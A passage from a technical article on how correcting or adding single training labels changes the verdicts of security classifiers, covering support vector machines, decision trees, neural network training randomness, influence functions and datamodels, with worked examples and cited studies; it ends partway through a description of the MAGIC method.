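- Those with a margin below 1 have the maximum weight, $C$. Some of them are on the wrong side of the boundary, and others are on the right side but too close to it.

The instances with non-zero weights are the support vectors. Okumura, Suzuki and Takeuchi (2018) point out in *Quick sensitivity analysis for incremental data modification* that adding or deleting an instance with a margin above 1 does not change the solution. On the labels $-1,-1,-1,+1,+1$, a support vector machine with a $C$ of at least 2 puts the boundary halfway between 2 and 3 calls, and its only support vectors are the files with 2 and 3 calls. The file with 14 calls gets a score of 23, so adding it does not change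 the solution.

Relabelling a wide-margin instance can change the classifier even when deleting it would not. If an instance has a margin of 3, the opposite label gives it a margin of $-3$, so it enters the solution as a support vector and can go from having no influence to having the maximum. Operators therefore cannot rely on the current list of support vectors to tell which labels matter.

The cap $C$ limits a relabelled instance's influence on the classifier, so a correction can fail. In the five-file example with only $x=4$ labelled malicious, the boundary moves to 3.5 and that file gets a score of 1 if $C$ is 2 or more. If $C$ is 0.25, the file's weight reaches the cap while its score is still between $-0.75$ and $-0.5$, and the classifier still labels it benign. The exact score depends on the software because the solution does not fully determine the intercept. An operator can raise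 the cap for a single instance by weighting it more heavily in training, much as Miller and colleagues did for reviewed files.

A training instance can have a large effect even when its weight $\alpha_j$ is capped, because it contributes $\alpha_j K(x_j,x)$ to the score of $x$, and $K$ can be large when the features are. A file with 14 suspicious calls and a wrong "benign" label would still move a linear support vector machine a long way. Some versions of the method also square the loss, which removes the cap.

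### Following the solution exactly

Cauwenberghs and Poggio's *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (2001) presents a procedure that computes the new solution from the old one when an operator adds a single instance. The procedure gives the same result as full retraining and traces how the effect of a label spreads.

1. The procedure gives the new instance a weight of zero. If its margin is above 1, the old solution is already the new one, and the procedure stops.
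2. Otherwise it raises the weight gradually. At the same time it adjusts the intercept and the weights of the instances whose margin is exactly 1, so that their margins stay at 1. All these adjustments, and the resulting changes in every other margin, are proportional to the increase in the new weight.
3. It continues until some instance changes group. An old support vector's weight may fall to zero or reach $C$, or an instance from one of the other groups may arrive at a margin of exactly 1. The procedure then recalculates the rates of change and goes on.
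4. It ends when the new instance reaches a margin of 1 or its weight reaches $C$.

The response is therefore piecewise linear, and its slope can change wherever two segments meet. For example, suppose we take the support vector machine with its boundary at 2.5, set $C$ to 20, and add a benign item with a feature value of 2.6 (the feature can be read as an average, so that fractions make sense). The classifier currently calls this item malicious, with a score of 0.2. As the new item's weight rises from 0 to 5, the weight of $x=2$ falls from 2 to 0 and that of $x=3$ rises from 2 to 5. These changes cancel the new item's effect, so no score changes. Then $x=2$ stops being a support vector. As the new weight rises from 5 to 12.5, the boundary moves from 2.5 to 2.8 and the new item's score falls from 0.2 to $-1$.

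Anyone who judged this edit by its initial effect would have predicted no response. Cauwenberghs and Poggio discuss an existing shortcut for deletions that extrapolates from the first segment in this way, and report that it works in most but not all cases.

They also show that raising the new instance's weight never lowers its margin. The margin rises at a rate equal to the squared distance between the new instance and the nearest combination of the instances with a margin of exactly 1. An item that sits between existing support vectors, as 2.6 does between 2 and 3, has a distance of zero, so its label has no effect until it displaces one of them. The operator can count on the direction of the effect on the edited item but not on its size, and the guarantee does not extend to other items.

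The procedure can also remove an instance by lowering its weight to zero, which gives the same solution as training without it. Relabelling therefore takes two runs, one to remove the instance and one to add it back with its new label. Undoing an edit restores the earlier scores, except in occasional cases where the intercept is not fully determined. Undoing an edit also restores the scores in regularised logistic regression if the operator retrains in full until training converges, because the total loss has a single lowest point. It may not restore them if training uses a warm start and stops early.

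Few people seem to have used the exact update in practice. Laskov, Gehl and colleagues (2006), in *Incremental Support Vector Learning*, found only a handful of follow-up papers and no report of a successful application. They calculated that the computation in each step grows with the square of the number of training instances seen so far, and they made the update 5 to 20 times faster by redesigning its storage and arithmetic. One intended use was network intrusion detection. Karasuyama and Takeuchi (2009), in *Multiple Incremental Decremental Learning of Support Vector Machines*, extended the update to handle several additions and deletions at once, which suits an operator who saves up a day's corrections.

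Ordinary retraining is often fast enough to replace all this. In *A centroid based framework for text classification in itsm environments* (2025), refitting a support vector machine after adding one IT support ticket took 9.4 seconds, not counting the conversion of text into features. An operator who wants to test a single edit on a model of that size can retrain it and look at the result. Testing both possible labels for each of 1,000 candidate items, to find those most worth reviewing, would take over five hours. For such searches, Okumura and colleagues calculate limits on the new scores without retraining, and *Tighter Bound Estimation of Sensitivity Analysis for Incremental and Decremental Data Modification* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2020) narrows those limits. A later section covers how useful these limits are.

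### When the threshold moves too

So far the threshold has stayed at 0. Resetting it after retraining to keep the false positive rate on target changes verdicts in a way that operators cannot see from the scores alone.

Suppose an operator accepts a false positive rate of 1% and sets the threshold using 1,000 benign files. Ten of them score above the threshold of 0.5. An edit then raises the scores of six of the other files, all from one accounting program, from 0.3 to 0.7. Sixteen benign files now score above 0.5, so the operator has to raise the threshold, say to 0.6, to get back to ten. A malicious file with a score of 0.55 was detected before and is now missed, though it may have nothing in common with the accounting program or the edited instance. Its score did not change, so the operator would not find this effect by comparing the file's scores before and after the edit.

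In the reverse case, the operator corrects six false alarms, their scores fall, and only four benign files remain above 0.5. To hold the false-alarm rate at 1%, the operator has to lower the threshold until six other benign files are above it. Compared with keeping the threshold at 0.5, this catches more malware but creates six new false alarms in place of the corrected ones.

A stricter false-alarm target makes the threshold more sensitive to individual files. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same 1,000 files allow a single false alarm, so the threshold depends on the one or two highest benign scores. Any training edit that changes those scores can change verdicts on files of any kind. A larger set of benign files makes the threshold steadier if the files are varied and were not mostly produced by a few programs.

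Resetting the threshold can also correct verdicts that an edit changed. If an edit shifts every score by the same amount, no verdicts change once the operator resets the threshold, so the $1/n$ term in the hat matrix drops out and only the tilt matters. In the example with 14 suspicious calls, retraining pushed two malicious files down to $-0.14$ and 0, but the highest benign score was $-0.28$. The order of the files had not changed, and a new threshold of $-0.2$ would classify all six correctly. With one feature, this always works as long as the line still slopes upwards. With many features, an edit can change their relative weights and put a benign file above a malicious one that used to score higher, and then no threshold will restore both verdicts.

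## Decision trees, neural networks and the randomness of training

When an instance's training weight increases slightly, a linear classifier's scores change gradually, but a decision tree's scores can jump because the training program can build a different tree. Neural networks are difficult to predict for another reason, which is that training one twice on identical data usually produces two different classifiers.

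### Near-tied splits

A training program builds a decision tree from the top down. At each node it tries many yes-or-no tests on the features, called splits, and keeps the one that best separates the labels. It then repeats the search within the two resulting groups and never reconsiders an earlier choice. A common measure of separation is the Gini index, which Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, use for their trees. With two labels it is

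$$G = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big(1 - p_b^2 - (1-p_b)^2\big).$$

Here the split sends $n_b$ of the node's $n$ instances down branch $b$, and $p_b$ is the fraction of those instances that are malicious. A perfect split has an index of 0, and the program picks the split with the lowest index.

Suppose a training set has 100 files, 50 of them labelled malicious, and the tree has room for one split. It can split on whether a file is packed (compressed in a way that hides its code) or whether it is unsigned. Packing has the lower index, 0.241 against 0.255 for the signature, so the program splits on packing. The operator then finds that one unsigned, unpacked file labelled benign is malware, and relabels it. This swaps the two values, so the program now splits on the signature.

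| Files | Number | Malicious | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed, unsigned | 40 | 38 | malicious | malicious |
| Packed, signed | 10 | 5 | malicious | benign |
| Unpacked, unsigned | 11 | 5, then 6 | benign | malicious |
| Unpacked, signed | 39 | 2 | benign | benign |

If a file's score is the malicious share of its branch, the relabelled file and the ten others in its row go from 0.14 to 0.86. The packed, signed files go from 0.86 to 0.14, and five of them are malware that the old tree detected. If the program had kept the old split, the unpacked files would have gone from 0.14 to 0.16 and no verdict would have changed. The tree misclassifies 14 of the 100 files both before and after the edit, although 21 verdicts have changed. In a deeper tree, the program would also have to rebuild everything below the new split, because the groups there would contain different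 files.

How often an edit changes a split depends on how close the runner-up is. Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, added instances to trained models and deleted others, then checked whether each split was still the best. It usually was after a change to a single instance, but after changes to between 0.1% and 1% of the data, the runner-up had usually overtaken it. They also give a condition for a split to be robust to an edit affecting a share $\lambda$ of the data: its gain (its improvement in separation) must exceed the runner-up's gain divided by $1-\lambda$. For 1% of the data, that requires a lead of about 1%. The condition can't be a worst-case guarantee, because changing one label in 100 overturned a lead of nearly 6% in the example.

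Edits also differ greatly in how much of a tree they change. Nodes near the bottom hold few instances, so each label there counts for more. Brophy and Lowd built forests that rebuild only the parts a deletion affects. On average over 14 datasets, their basic version could delete 257 randomly chosen instances in the time one full retraining took. It could delete only 52 when each deleted instance was the one out of 1,000 that forced the most rebuilding.

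### Forests and boosted trees

A random forest reduces these jumps by averaging many trees, each of which considers a random selection of features at every node. If a label changes the top split in 3 trees out of 100, and a file's score in those trees falls from 0.86 to 0.14, its overall score falls by only about 0.02. Brophy and Lowd consider it very unlikely that one deletion would change the top split of every tree. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) write in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* that random forests were developed mainly for stability, although averaging makes the model harder to interpret.

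Trees are also more stable when they consider fewer splits. In the "extremely randomised" trees that *DynFrs* (2024) uses, each node compares about 5 to 20 candidate thresholds on a feature, while an ordinary tree might compare more than 100,000, so the chosen threshold more often stays the same after an edit to the training data. HedgeCut, a system described in the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023), identifies during training which splits a few deletions might change and stores alternative subtrees for them. An operator of such a system could find out in advance which parts of a tree are sensitive to deletions.

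In boosting, the method used in Joyce and colleagues' malware detector, each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier trees, so a change to one tree alters the task of every later tree. The later trees may partly compensate for the change on the training files, but they won't necessarily do so on other files. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* that removing one or a few instances often caused small but significant changes to the structure of boosted trees.

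That finding is compatible with Lin and colleagues' result that a single instance rarely changes a given split, because a boosted model has many splits. A model with 100 trees of 20 leaves each has 1,900 splits. If each split had an independent 0.1% chance of changing, there would be an 85% chance that at least one changed.

Different decision trees can still make similar predictions. Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, reran a tree-based optimiser 20 times on each of 127 software-engineering problems with different random draws. Under the default settings, the runs gave similar predictions on only 364 of 12,700 test cases. Changing how the optimiser used its labels, how complex the trees could grow and how it scored splits raised this to 1,740, while the trees remained just as varied. These trees learned from at most 200 labels, so the predictions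 of a malware detector trained on millions of files would probably vary less between runs.

### Why the same data can give different networks

Small changes in the data can change an ordinary decision tree a lot, but the same data and settings always give the same tree. Training a neural network twice on the same data with the same settings often gives two different networks. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each of which reduces the loss on a small batch of instances. Unlike the loss of regularised logistic regression, a network's loss has many low points, and small differences during training determine which one the network ends up near.

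These differences arise partly because the program draws new starting weights and shuffles the training instances for each run. It may also alter instances at random, for example by flipping images, or switch off random parts of the network during training. Rounding can add further variation. Computers round each result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum, and fast software for graphics processors does not always keep the order fixed.

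Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured these sources separately. They trained a 14-layer network to sort small photographs into ten classes, with 100 runs for each source in which only that source varied. Accuracy was around 90% and hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point. But two models from the same set disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images, whether the runs differed in starting weights, data order or only rounding.

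They then changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. In one pair of runs, the gap in accuracy was 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. The final accuracies were nearly equal, but models that started with only this difference disagreed on 10.6% of the test images. The same change to a linear model altered no test predictions, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to produce the instability.

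The amount of disagreement depends on the task and the network. It was about 0.5% for a network that classified handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, and about 5% for a larger network on the photographs. The rate for a malware detector could be inside or outside this range, so operators have to measure it on their own detector.

### Sensitivity early in training

More recent experiments show when training runs diverge. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, and slightly changed one copy's weights. They trained both copies on identical batches, with no other randomness. To see whether the copies had reached the same low point of the loss, they mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions and checked whether the loss rose in between.

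At the start of training, changing one weight was enough to make copies of a network settle in different minima of the loss. The same change had much less effect after 0.5% of training, and after half of training only very large changes still mattered. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's did not remove the difference, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions. Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and using a wider, shallower network each made training steadier, but even together they did not remove the early sensitivity. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same early sensitivity to a change of size $10^{-7}$.

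An earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen seems to conflict with this, because their models varied almost as much when the randomness began after 50 of the 500 passes through the data. But they left the randomness on from that point, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. They also measured the spread in accuracy, and two networks near the same low point can still disagree on individual items.

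Kwok and colleagues found that already trained networks were far more stable than new ones, which gives an operator reason to expect a warm start to stay closer to the existing model than a cold start would. However, they also found that for some language models, longer initial training made later training less stable.

### Variation in security classifiers

Studies of security classifiers have found that results vary enough between training runs to affect conclusions. *Unveiling the Flaws* (2024) trained two anomaly detectors for an industrial control system with 25 different seeds, the numbers a program uses to generate its random draws. F1, a score that combines detection rate and precision, often differed by more than 5% between seeds.

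*Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) examines models that recognise people by their typing. The researchers retrained two models three times on each of five portions of the data. Training randomness alone accounted for 58% of the variance in error between portions for one model and 19% for the other.

An unusually good result in one training run also tends not to carry over to the next. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) trained 40 intrusion detectors with different seeds for each of four configurations and saved each detector at seven points during training. Using the test labels to pick each detector's best saved version gave average scores 0.12 to 0.33 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than using the version from the point that worked best for the other 39 detectors. Most of the apparent gain was therefore specific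 to individual runs.

### The error that no predictor can remove

Run-to-run variation limits how well anyone can predict the result of an edit. Let $s(D')$ be the score that an item gets after training on the edited set $D'$, and let $\hat s(D')$ be a prediction of it made from the data alone. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, a paper on a method that a later section covers, split the average squared error into two parts:

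$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat s(D') - s(D'))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\hat s(D') - \mathbb{E}[s(D')]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(s(D') - \mathbb{E}[s(D')])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the randomness of training. The cross term is zero because the prediction is a fixed number and the score's deviations from its mean average to zero.

Suppose a file's score after an edit averages 0.51 across training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A method that predicts 0.56 has an average squared error of $0.05^2 + 0.04^2 = 0.0041$, or a typical error of 0.064. A method that predicts 0.51 still has a typical error of 0.04. No prediction based only on the training data can do better, because the same data produce different scores in different runs.

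Whether an edit changes the classifier's output then becomes a matter of probability. Suppose a relabelled malicious file's score after retraining averages 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the file gets its new label in about two-thirds of runs. A correction could therefore work after one retraining and fail after the next, with no further edits.

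### Mistaking variation for the effect of a label

Suppose a detector with a blocking threshold of 0.5 gives an accounting program a score of 0.46. The operator adds a label to one unrelated file and retrains, and the score rises to 0.55, so the detector blocks the program. When the operator deletes the label and retrains again, the score falls to 0.49 and the program passes. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the label caused the false alarm.

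More runs give a different picture. In this invented example, the operator trains five models without the label and five with it, and the accounting program gets these scores:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the label | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| With the label | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The mean scores with and without the label differ by only 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.02, although the label seemed to raise the score by 0.09. The detector would have blocked the program in three of the five runs with the label and two of the five without it. The operator has deleted a useful correction for no good reason, and the false alarm may well return.

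Comparing many files makes an operator more likely to mistake random variation for the effect of an edit. If a file's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.04, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.057. Out of 1,000 such files, about 110 will have scores that change by 0.09 or more without any edit. An operator who looks through the largest changes after an edit will always find some this large, and can easily think of reasons for them.

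Some researchers have therefore redefined influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats a training set as producing a range of possible models, and measures an instance's influence by how much removing it changes that range. *f-INE* (2025) measures influence by how easily one could tell training runs that include the instance from runs that leave it out. By either measure, the label in the example has little influence on the accounting program, because the two rows of scores overlap almost completely.

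### Fixed seeds

The easiest remedy is to use the same seed every time. If everything else is also deterministic, the training set alone determines the model, and the irreducible part of the error is zero. Deleting a newly added label and retraining from scratch then restores the old model exactly, so the operator can at least be sure that any change in predictions came from the edit.

Fixing the seed often doesn't hold the randomness of training constant. For most of the anomaly detectors in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), runs on graphics processors could differ even with the same seed. Summers and Dinneen could switch off this variation in the software they tested, but doing so reduced its speed by about 15%. Adding or deleting an instance can also change how the program shuffles all the others, even with the same seed. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by keeping every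 instance in its place and giving the deleted ones a weight of zero.

Even when training is repeatable, its response to a changed label can be hard to predict. A single label changes the weights by more than the tiny amounts that sent Kwok and colleagues' copies to different low points. If that label appears early in training, the response can include many changes unrelated to the label's meaning. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that simple predictions work only if training is smooth, so that doubling a small change in an instance's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, but developers can often make them so, sometimes just by starting from a network that has already trained for a few hundred steps.

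An operator's findings from one seed may also not apply to another. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, ranked blocks of training text by their effect on small language models that were learning arithmetic. Within one run, the rankings predicted the results of retraining over short stretches. Between runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimiser, rankings of the same blocks correlated at no more than 0.09. Patterns for whole types of text, such as worked examples, carried over between runs. If security classifiers behave similarly, operators may be able to tell which kinds of labels matter even when they cannot tell which individual labels do.

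### Averaging several models

Operators can also reduce the variation by training several models with different seeds and averaging their scores. With $m$ independent runs, the variance of the average is the single-run variance divided by $m$. Summers and Dinneen found that two single models disagreed on 10.7% of the photographs, two averages of five models on 4.1%, and two averages of twenty models on 2.0%. Training compute rises in proportion to the number of models. Averaging five snapshots saved during one run takes less compute, and it reduced variation by about as much as averaging two or three separate models would.

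Averaging over training runs makes the typical response to an edit easier to see, but small effects still take many runs to measure. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.04 across runs, an operator needs only two runs with a label and two without it to measure an effect of 0.08 with a standard error half the size of the effect. For an effect of 0.01, the same relative precision takes 128 runs of each kind.

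The benefit also depends on which model the operator deploys. An operator who averages ten runs to test a label and then deploys one of them knows the label's average effect, but the deployed model still varies as much as any single run. Deploying the average of all ten makes scores steadier from one retraining to the next. However, averaging removes only the random part of the error, and the operator still has to predict the average response.

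## Estimating the effect of an edit without retraining

An operator with a thousand candidate edits, or a network that takes days to train, would do better to calculate each response from the existing model than to retrain for every edit. Statisticians had a method for this by the early 1980s, long before anyone applied it to large classifiers. Its estimates are good for linear classifiers but poor for many neural networks. A 2025 version is almost exact for some networks, but it requires several training runs for every item whose response the operator wants to predict.

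### The influence function

The method gives every training instance $i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training. Ordinary training uses a weight of 1 for every instance, and a weight of 0 removes the instance. The score $s_t$ of an item $t$ after training is then a function of all these weights, and a straight line approximates it for small changes:

$$s_t(w) \approx s_t(\mathbf 1) + \sum_i \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1).$$

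The derivative in the sum is the influence of instance $i$ on item $t$. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to calculate it for large models without retraining. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let $L_i$ be the loss on instance $i$. Training stops where the total loss has zero slope. Raising $w_i$ slightly adds some slope at that point, and the parameters have to move until the curvature of the loss cancels it. The Hessian $H$, a table of the second derivatives of the average loss (including any regularisation), records that curvature. The result is

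$$\frac{d\theta}{dw_i} = -\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\nabla L_i(\theta),$$

where $n$ is the number of training instances and $\nabla L_i$ is the slope of the loss on instance $i$. Multiplying by the slope of $s_t$ with respect to the parameters turns this shift into a change in the item's score.

Relabelling moves one unit of weight from the old version of an instance to the new one. If the label of $x$ changes from $y$ to $y'$, the parameters shift by

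$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\big(\nabla L(x,y') - \nabla L(x,y)\big).$$

A label cannot change by a small amount. Koh and Liang point out that an approximation designed for small changes still applies to relabelling, because the weight can move gradually from the instance with its old label to the same instance with its new one.

### One changed label in logistic regression

For logistic regression the formula becomes simple enough to read. Let the labels be 0 for benign and 1 for malicious, and let $p$ be the probability of malice that the model gives to $x$. The slope of the loss is then $(p-y)\,x$. It equals $p\,x$ with the old label 0 and $(p-1)\,x$ with the new label 1, so the difference is $-x$. The score of item $t$ changes by

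$$\Delta s_t \approx \frac{1}{n}\,x_t^{T} H^{-1} x, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^{T} + \lambda I.$$

Each factor has a meaning for the operator:

- $x$ lists the relabelled file's features, which determine where the new label pushes the parameters. The probability $p$ has dropped out of this factor because the pulls of the old and new labels always sum to 1.
- $H^{-1}$ describes how easily the parameters move in each direction. Koh and Liang read it as the "resistance" of the other training points. An instance contributes most resistance at the threshold, where $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, and only 0.0475 when the model is 95% sure of it. A label on a file with rare features meets little resistance and moves the model a long way.
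- $x_t$ lists the features of the affected item. Its score rises if those features line up with the parameters that moved up, and falls if they line up with the ones that moved down.
- $1/n$ is the share of one label in the average loss. $H$ is also an average, so the two factors of $n$ cancel apart from regularisation. What matters is how many training files have similar features, not how large the whole training set is.

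For the relabelled file itself, the estimate is always positive, which is consistent with the exact methods' result that a new label moves its own file's prediction toward that label. For other items, the sign can differ from what similarity would suggest. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found training images of 7s that made the model less confident that a particular test image was a 7. A search for the most similar training images would have counted these images as helpful. An operator who assumes that a malicious label raises the score of every similar file relies on similarity in the same way.

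The formula is an approximation because the curvature changes as the model's parameters change. Suppose 20 training files have the same single feature, no other file has it, and one of the 20 is labelled malicious. Without regularisation, the model gives each of them a 5% probability of being malicious, which is a score of $-2.94$. The formula predicts that relabelling a second file as malicious will raise the score by $1/(20 \times 0.0475) = 1.05$, but retraining raises it by 0.75. If ten of the 20 files are already labelled malicious, the formula predicts that relabelling one more will raise the score by 0.200, and retraining raises it by 0.201. The estimate is therefore least accurate when the operator corrects a confident mistake.

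In least squares the curvature is constant and does not depend on the labels, so the influence function gives the entries of the hat matrix and predicts the effect of a relabelling exactly. Its prediction for an addition can be far off, because an unusual new instance changes the curvature that the formula treats as fixed. When the operator added a file with 14 suspicious calls to the five-file training set, the score of the file with 3 calls fell by 0.54. The influence function predicts a fall of 8.4 because it leaves out the division by $1+g(x_c,x_c)$, which was 15.6 in this case.

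The calculation takes little compute for a linear detector. With Joyce and colleagues' 2,568 features, $H$ has about 2,569 rows, which is small enough to invert directly. Once the operator has $H^{-1}x$ for an edit, estimating the edit's effect on each further item takes one dot product.

### A test at the threshold

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) tested the relabelling formula on verdicts, which are what an operator cares about. For a given test item, the program estimates how much each possible relabelling would move the predicted probability. It adds up the largest effects until the total would move the probability across the threshold. The researchers then changed those labels, retrained, and checked whether the verdict had changed.

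The experiments used logistic regression on five datasets: loan defaults, film reviews, graded essays, hate speech and tweets. The program found a set of labels to change for 61% to 100% of the test items. Retraining then confirmed the predicted change in 87% of cases for hate speech, 80% for loans, 68% to 75% for film reviews and tweets, and only 51% or 52% for essays.

These tests are demanding because the program stops as soon as the predicted total crosses the threshold, so a slight overestimate is enough to make the prediction fail. An operator could allow for this by relabelling more items than the formula requires. But the sets contained many labels, and errors grow when edits act together, as the next section explains. Still, on one dataset the method was wrong about the verdict in nearly half the cases, even though its derivation is sound and it was applied to the kind of model that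 suits it best.

Relabelling also had a much stronger effect than removal in the experiment. Changing a hate-speech verdict took an average of 49 relabellings or 412 removals, and changing a loan verdict took 67 or 440. The gap fits relabelling's constant total pull of 1, since removing a benign label from a file with a 5% probability of malice takes away a pull of only 0.05.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 1,000 of the 9,632 hate-speech training items. The model then classified the sentence "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech. The program traced the error to a single mislabelled training item, "TRUTH NO LIE". The two texts have no words in common, so a reviewer would be unlikely to connect them. The search took between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds per test item on a laptop processor.

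### Why the estimates failed in deep networks

Koh and Liang popularised the method in machine learning. They took a logistic regression for handwritten digits and one test image that it misclassified, then removed the 500 training images with the largest estimated effect, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They also applied the method to a small neural network, although the derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point. To avoid building $H$ for larger models, they used a procedure that needs only products of $H$ with a list of numbers.

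*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) describes that 2,600-parameter network as one of the few deep networks for which anyone had shown the method to work. Basu and colleagues started with an even smaller network that sorts irises by species, for which they could compute $H$ exactly. They also retrained from the existing parameters instead of a new random start, which should have favoured the estimates.

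The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making it deeper also lowered the correlation considerably. Basu and colleagues attribute part of this to the more sharply curved losses of deeper networks, which made a straight-line approximation become inaccurate sooner. In larger networks the approximate calculation with $H$ added error, and accuracy varied from one test item to another. On ImageNet, a very large photograph collection, even the effects they measured by retraining were noisy.

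Bae and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that the usual estimates for networks often approximate the effect of continuing to train the current network without the instance, under a penalty for moving far from its present behaviour, rather than the effect of retraining. That may be closer to a warm start than to a cold one, but it does not show an operator what a fresh training run will produce. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause of influence functions' fragility still unclear and re-examined the procedures researchers use to check the estimates.

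### Changing labels in boosted trees

Decision trees have no smooth parameters to differentiate where they choose splits. Most influence methods for boosted trees therefore assume that every split stays the same and only the values in the leaves change. Under that assumption, one label has an effect much like the one in logistic regression. Relabelling a file from benign to malicious raises the value of its leaf in a given tree by

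$$\frac{\eta}{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j) + \lambda},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the sum covers the training files in that leaf. If a leaf holds 20 files with a probability of 30% each, $\eta$ is 0.1 and there is no regularisation, the value rises by 0.024. Later trees then respond to the changed errors.

Brophy and colleagues compared eight methods, several of them of this kind, on 22 datasets and four implementations of boosted trees, including LightGBM. Two of the datasets concern security, one with 4,601 emails and the other with 250,000 tweets, all labelled as spam or legitimate. For the label-edit experiment, they picked 100 random test items per dataset. Each method ranked the training instances by how much relabelling them should raise the loss on the test item. They then changed the labels of the top 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, retrained each time, and measured how much the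 loss actually rose.

On the 13 smaller datasets, the best method was LeafRefit, which keeps the splits and recalculates every leaf value with the new label. Three others also ranked highly: LeafInfluence, which approximates LeafRefit with derivatives; TreeSim, which measures how often two items land in the same leaf, giving more weight to small leaves; and TREX, which fits a simpler model to those similarities. BoostIn, which adds up an instance's effects tree by tree, did best in most of the other experiments but ranked lower here. Methods that find influential removals are therefore not always the best at finding influential relabellings.

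Estimating the influence of every training email on one test email took 0.12 seconds with TreeSim and 1.2 seconds with TREX. Leave-one-out retraining, which trains one new model per training email, took 51 minutes. LeafRefit was slower still, at 2 hours and 12 minutes. Brophy and colleagues suggest TREX or TreeSim for larger datasets.

Leave-one-out retraining did badly in these experiments, often only slightly better than a random choice, even though it measures the true effect of a single edit. Brophy and colleagues explain that this effect includes any changes the edit causes in the splits, which do not carry over when many labels change together. The fixed-split methods leave out these changes and rely on similarity, which is a better guide to which group of labels supports a prediction.

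The same finding is bad news for an operator about to change one label. The estimates from the fixed-split methods correlated only weakly with the measured effects of removing single instances, and these methods leave out the jumps that make single edits to trees hard to predict. The experiment also scored the methods on how well they chose labels that matter, not on whether they correctly predicted the size of a change.

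### Datamodels and how to score them

A different approach treats training as a black box and learns from examples how it responds. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) use the term datamodel for a function that predicts a trained model's output on a given item from a description of the training set. Datamodels are usually linear, with one coefficient per training instance, and the prediction is a constant plus the sum of the coefficients of the instances in the set. To fit a datamodel, researchers train many models on random subsets and regress their outputs on which instances each subset contained.

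One of the methods that Brophy and colleagues tested trains 4,000 models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compares the average loss on an item between models trained with and without each instance. It does not require a convex loss or any derivative, but the training runs take time. They took 45 minutes for the small email dataset. For a detector that takes an hour to train, they would take more than five months on one machine.

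Any method that predicts outputs from the training set can be scored in the same way, whether it uses regression or derivatives. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, which Ilyas and Engstrom compute as follows:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training set, each leaving out the same share of the instances, for example 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on one test item.
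3. Predict each of those losses with the method under test, without retraining.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.
5. Repeat for other test items and average the correlations.

A score of 1 means the method ranks the training subsets correctly for every item, and a score near 0 means it does no better than guessing. The score measures how well the method ranks training subsets for a fixed item, but an operator who has chosen an edit usually wants to know which items it will affect most. A method could rank the training subsets correctly for every item and still overestimate the response of some items tenfold.

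### Differentiating through the whole training run

The classical formula needs only the final model, because for a convex loss the path that training took does not matter. In a neural network it does matter. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, follows that path backwards and so calculates the influence function exactly instead of approximating it. It works as follows:

1. Fix all the randomness in training, so that the instance weights alone determine the final network.
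2. Train the network with all weights at 1, saving enough intermediate states to reconstruct the rest.
3. Choose an output, such as the loss on one file, and calculate how it would respond to a small change in the final parameters.
4. Go back one training step. Calculate how the weight of each instance in that step's batch affected the output through that step, and how the output would respond to a change in the parameters as they were before it.
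5. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each instance's contributions from all steps.

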